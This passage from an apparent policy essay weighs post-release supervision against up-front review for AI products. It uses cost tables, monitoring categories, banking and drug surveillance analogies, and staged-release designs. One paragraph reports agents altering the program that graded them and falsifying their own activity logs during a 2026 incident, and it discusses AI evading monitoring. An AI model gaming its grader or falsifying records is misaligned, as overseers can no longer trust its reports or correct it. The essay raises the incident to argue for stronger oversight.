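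| Days to detect and stop the defect | Expected harm | Benefit lost to review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 900 | Release and watch |
| 120 | 1,200 | 900 | Review first |

The two sides are equal at 90 days. If the defect were half as likely, the supervisor would have 180 days to find and stop it before review became the better choice. A company that wants to skip review therefore needs evidence about *t* as well as evidence that its update is probably good.

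Real detection times vary widely. Waymo updated its last car about eight weeks after the first known school-bus case, which would put the expected harm in this example at 560. Detection is often much slower for medical devices. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between a device's authorisation and its recall, which would put the expected harm at 4,580, about five times the benefit lost to review. That comparison is unfair to device makers, because some defects may have appeared long after authorisation, and a maker may have known of a defect before the recall. Even so, assuming a *t* of 30 days requires evidence.

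### What the model leaves out

The model adds up everybody's gains and losses, but a company may count only its own. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyses a company that earns the same from its product whether the product is good or harmful. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. In the example above, when detection takes 120 days, a company that paid for only a tenth of the harm would count 120 instead of 1,200. If it received the full benefit, it would release without a review, even though society would do better with one.

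According to Henry and colleagues, making the company pay for all the harm would fix this problem only when the company also receives all the benefit of a good product. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability could discourage useful products.

An update can also benefit some people and harm others. The newer version of the mammography program Transpara scored some cancers higher and others lower than its predecessor did. Even if the new version is better overall, it may be unfair to the women whose cancers it scored lower.

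Review also misses some defects, so the model counts only those that review would catch. If one update in ten had a serious defect and review caught half of them, *q* would be 0.05, and the remaining defects would reach the public with or without review. Nobody seems to have measured *q* for any of these products, and it can't be calculated from the recall studies.

The biggest omission from this calculation is loss that continues after the system stops. If a defect leaves permanent damage of *U*, the expected harm becomes *q* × (*h* × *t* + *U*). With *U* at 15,000 and detection in 30 days, that is 0.05 × (6,000 + 15,000), or 1,050. Up-front review then does better, even though the supervisor works quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions means being able to prevent or limit them beforehand.

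Waiting has drawbacks in that situation too. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that nobody can undo once it exists. People learn about it both by developing it and by letting time pass. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if the news is bad. The paper also argues that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further development taught people a lot without causing significant harm. That is a fair point about one pause, but a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small at the time.

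The model also leaves out the drawbacks of stopping the system. deVadoss simulates a system whose failure rate rises to 20%, with a fallback to human staff who fail 1% of the time. Switching to the staff prevents 19 failures in every 100 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if the extra burden per task, including any delay, is less than 0.19 of the harm from a failure. A regulator that counted only failures would always see switching as an improvement, however long people had to wait for the staff.

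### Six conditions for relying on supervision

The model and its omissions suggest six conditions that a scheme should meet before supervision replaces review:

1. The harm is limited and reversible. One mistake does little damage, and stopping the system ends it.
2. Failures are visible. Someone notices them soon and has a reason to report them.
3. There is a known baseline, meaning a measured level of performance that the supervisor can compare with current results.
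4. Rollback is rapid. The operator can quickly return to a safe earlier version or to human staff.
5. An independent supervisor has the authority to restrict or stop the system.
6. Monitoring can represent the behaviour that matters. The measurements cover the important ways of failing, and the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

Every approach in the comparison falls short on at least one of these.

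| Approach | Condition that fails most clearly | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, planned changes | Independent supervisor | For most sensitive uses, the maker assesses its own system and monitors it |
| FDA change plans | Visible failures | A gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, and the public plan summaries don't describe continuous monitoring |
| Continuous auditing | Behaviour that monitoring can represent | The tests cover only the chosen metrics, and an average can hide harm to a small group |
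| Pre-Cert | Known baseline | An appraisal of the company doesn't measure how well a particular product works |
| TEMPO | Known baseline | The FDA hasn't evaluated the device's effectiveness, and other care may explain patients' results |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Visible failures | A doctor can't see an illness the patient forgot to mention, and nobody has to follow up with every patient |
| US driverless cars | Limited and reversible harm | A software update can't undo an injury |
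| Frontier AI laws | Rapid rollback | Nobody can recall published model weights, and the possible harm is very large |
| Assessors inside AI companies | Independent supervisor | The assessors have no authority to stop anything |

Some approaches fail more than one condition. Under an FDA change plan, for example, the maker also judges whether its own update has passed. But a plan to retrain the clot detector for new scanners comes closer than most other approaches to meeting all six. The first assessment provides a baseline, the tests can cover both old and new scanners, and a hospital can return to the previous version or have radiologists read the scans without it. Because a missed clot can be fatal, the maker still needs to test the update before release, even if the FDA doesn't review the results.

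Rolling back software is often harder than it looks. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events for AI devices were still unresolved at the end of their study, 20 of them after more than three years. Many of these devices include hardware, though, and a recall can stay open while the maker deals with the last few units. Still, a maker should demonstrate that a rollback works before relying on it.

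There may also be no good version to return to. In one case in the AEGIS experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, the software rejected the new model while the alarm sounded for the one in use. A hospital in that position needs enough radiologists to take over, which is harder to arrange if it has cut staff because the AI worked well.

At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They contrast this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing itself checked on the regulator's behalf before two crashes killed 346 people. By NASA's standard, Doctronic's doctors are not independent judges of its AI.

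An outside supervisor matters less when a company suffers from its own mistakes. ETSI's imaginary online shop loses money when its sales forecasts are wrong, notices within days, and can return to its old forecasting method, so it has good reason to supervise itself. But a retailer whose hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants may never learn of the mistake, and the applicants suffer most of the harm.

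### What monitoring AI in operation involves

Two of the conditions, visible failures and behaviour that monitoring can represent, depend on what a supervisor can measure in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines this for the US standards institute NIST. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the clot detector.

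| Category | Question | Example for the clot detector |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still find as many clots? |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Do results arrive before the radiologist needs them? |
| Human factors | How do people and the system affect each other? | Have radiologists stopped looking closely at scans it clears? |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Could an intruder alter its results? |
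| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Do hospitals use it only for its approved purpose? |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society? | Do some groups of patients get worse care because of it? |

A quarterly accuracy test covers only the first row, but the other rows matter too. In January 2026, a Waymo started moving and drove past a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Testing the car's own perception wouldn't have revealed this human-factors failure. Human factors came up more often in the workshop than in the literature, which suggests to Rao and colleagues that researchers have neglected them.

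Even functionality is hard to monitor. Participants pointed to missing baselines, a lack of agreed thresholds for action, and too few cases with reliable correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for post-release surveillance. It calls for tests that need few expert labels and have known error rates, so that a hospital knows how often to expect false alarms and missed problems.

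The evidence is often spread among several organisations. Ziosi and colleagues list three sources for monitoring frontier AI: data on how customers integrate and use a model, data from the applications built on it, and reports of impacts and incidents. For a hiring tool, the model's supplier may hold the integration and usage data, the tool's vendor the application data, and rejected applicants much of the evidence of impacts. Each could see nothing wrong in the evidence they hold. A supervisor therefore needs the power to combine it, though contracts and privacy law may limit this.

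### Comparisons with banking and medicines

Surveillance in banking and medicine offers possible models for supervising AI while people use it. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments to the authorities. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares both with AI supervision and finds that 15 of 20 technical mechanisms, including usage records, output filters and off-switches, already have commercial technology behind them. Ansari's rating covers whether the technology exists, not whether a regulator could rely on it.

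The banking comparison suggests that companies can identify customers and keep records at very large scale. Over about thirty years, governments have extended this system to more than 200 jurisdictions and adjusted its reporting thresholds as they learned. But a payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, while a question to an AI system may contain a medical history or a private confession. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and leaves open whether existing privacy law allows sufficiently detailed monitoring.

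Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an AI agent's actions could identify its user even if the agent's own identifier does not. Publishing only totals protects people better but hides the unusual cases a supervisor most needs to see. Keeping records only briefly also protects people but makes later investigations harder. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 gives a default retention period of 30 days for its abuse-monitoring logs, so an investigator who learned of a problem after two months might find that the logs were gone. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most records on schedule but preserve those connected to a reported incident, under rules agreed beforehand.

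One advantage of drug surveillance is that a regulator runs the database, not the company. It also tracks the product in everyday use and looks for rare but severe harm among many minor reports. Ansari considers it the right model for monitoring the capabilities of AI systems after release. The FDA's experience with AI devices is a reason for caution, because the FDA also runs its own incident database, which still misses gradual drift. Participants in the NIST workshops said that current AI incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

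Evasion is a problem in banking too, because people can move money to countries with weaker controls. Ansari credits international cooperation with keeping the system working and warns that AI has nothing comparable. A company can move its computing abroad, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where no cloud provider can record its use or shut it off. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a government-level organisation running its own model, and only three gave partial protection. Ansari assigned these ratings alone, though a second person checked readiness for seven of the mechanisms. The conclusion about self-run models is still hard to dispute.

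AI systems may also evade monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during OpenAI's 2026 incident, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a separate system to record what an agent does. This would protect the record, but it wouldn't show how an agent would behave if it thought nobody was watching. For systems that may evade monitoring, the sealed random checks of real work that deVadoss proposes are better evidence than scheduled tests.

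Supervision of this kind needs qualified staff. Participants in the NIST workshops described trouble hiring experts and training existing staff, and warned that organisations without such people could become overconfident. If an independent reading takes a radiologist ten minutes, one audit of 400 scans takes about 67 hours. Using AI to evaluate AI would take less staff time, but someone would still have to check the evaluations. Automatic user surveys are no substitute either, since one participant expected only unhappy users to answer. A regulator that replaces up-front review with supervision should therefore expect to reassign its staff to supervision, and may not save much of their time.

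### Mixed designs

Regulators can combine supervision with up-front review, as the best policy in Henry and colleagues' model does. A decision-maker tests a product until the evidence is good enough to release it or bad enough to abandon it. After release, the decision-maker keeps learning about the product and withdraws it if confidence falls below a third limit. Henry and colleagues conclude that where regulators use approval, it should be lenient. Their reasoning assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, so it suits a hiring tool better than a model whose weights anyone can copy.

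A regulator also has to decide whether to reopen an approval. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only after they begin and that are costly to undo. It concludes that in some circumstances the regulator should commit in advance not to re-evaluate. Replacing a software version usually costs much less than separating two merged companies, so the case for continuing to re-evaluate should be stronger for most AI products.

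For the clot detector, a mixed design might work like this:

1. The maker records a small change, such as a correction to how the program loads large scans, and runs automatic tests before releasing it.
2. For planned retraining, the maker also tests the new version on old and new scanners against agreed limits. It then releases the version to a few hospitals, where radiologists still read every scan.
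3. If the new version crosses a limit, hospitals return to the old one and an outside reviewer examines the problem.
4. A new purpose, or a change for which nobody has agreed a test, always needs full review.

Staged release can reduce harm, but only if defects show up quickly among a few users. In the earlier example, suppose *h* is 400 instead of 200 and the supervisor can detect a defect in 30 days. The maker could release the update to a tenth of users for those 30 days, then to everyone else only if no defect appears.

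| Choice | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Review for 90 days | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Release to a tenth of users for 30 days | 60 | 270 | 330 |
| Release to a tenth of users for 300 days | 600 | 2,700 | 3,300 |

The short staged release is the cheapest choice. But if the supervisor needs a fixed number of cases to find the defect, a tenth of the users will take ten times as long to supply them. As the last row shows, the staged release is then worse than an ordinary review. This problem arises when failures are rare. By the 3/*n* rule used for Utah's renewals, even 1,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

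Light review has a different weakness because somebody must decide which changes are small. The number of altered lines of code is a poor guide. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from one change interacting with an older feature. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the categories of change in advance and later examine a random sample of the changes the maker called small. The maker would still need to compare each version with the original and limit retests with something like the error budgets proposed for continuous auditing.

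The limits that trigger a full review should also be fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a set level, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. A company under commercial pressure may find reasons to treat each warning about its AI system as an exception. If the system automatically returned to its previous version when it passed a limit, the company would have to justify resuming use of the new one.

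Other laws already make permission depend on what happens after it is granted. deVadoss gives two American examples. An aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate remains effective only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules, and a regulator can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval if later studies fail to confirm its benefit.

For frontier models, the stages could be ordered by how hard each is to reverse. A developer might first use a model internally under restrictions, then give it to selected partners, then offer it to the public from its own servers. The developer can withdraw the model at any of these stages, although it can't undo harm already done. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, so any full review would have to come first.
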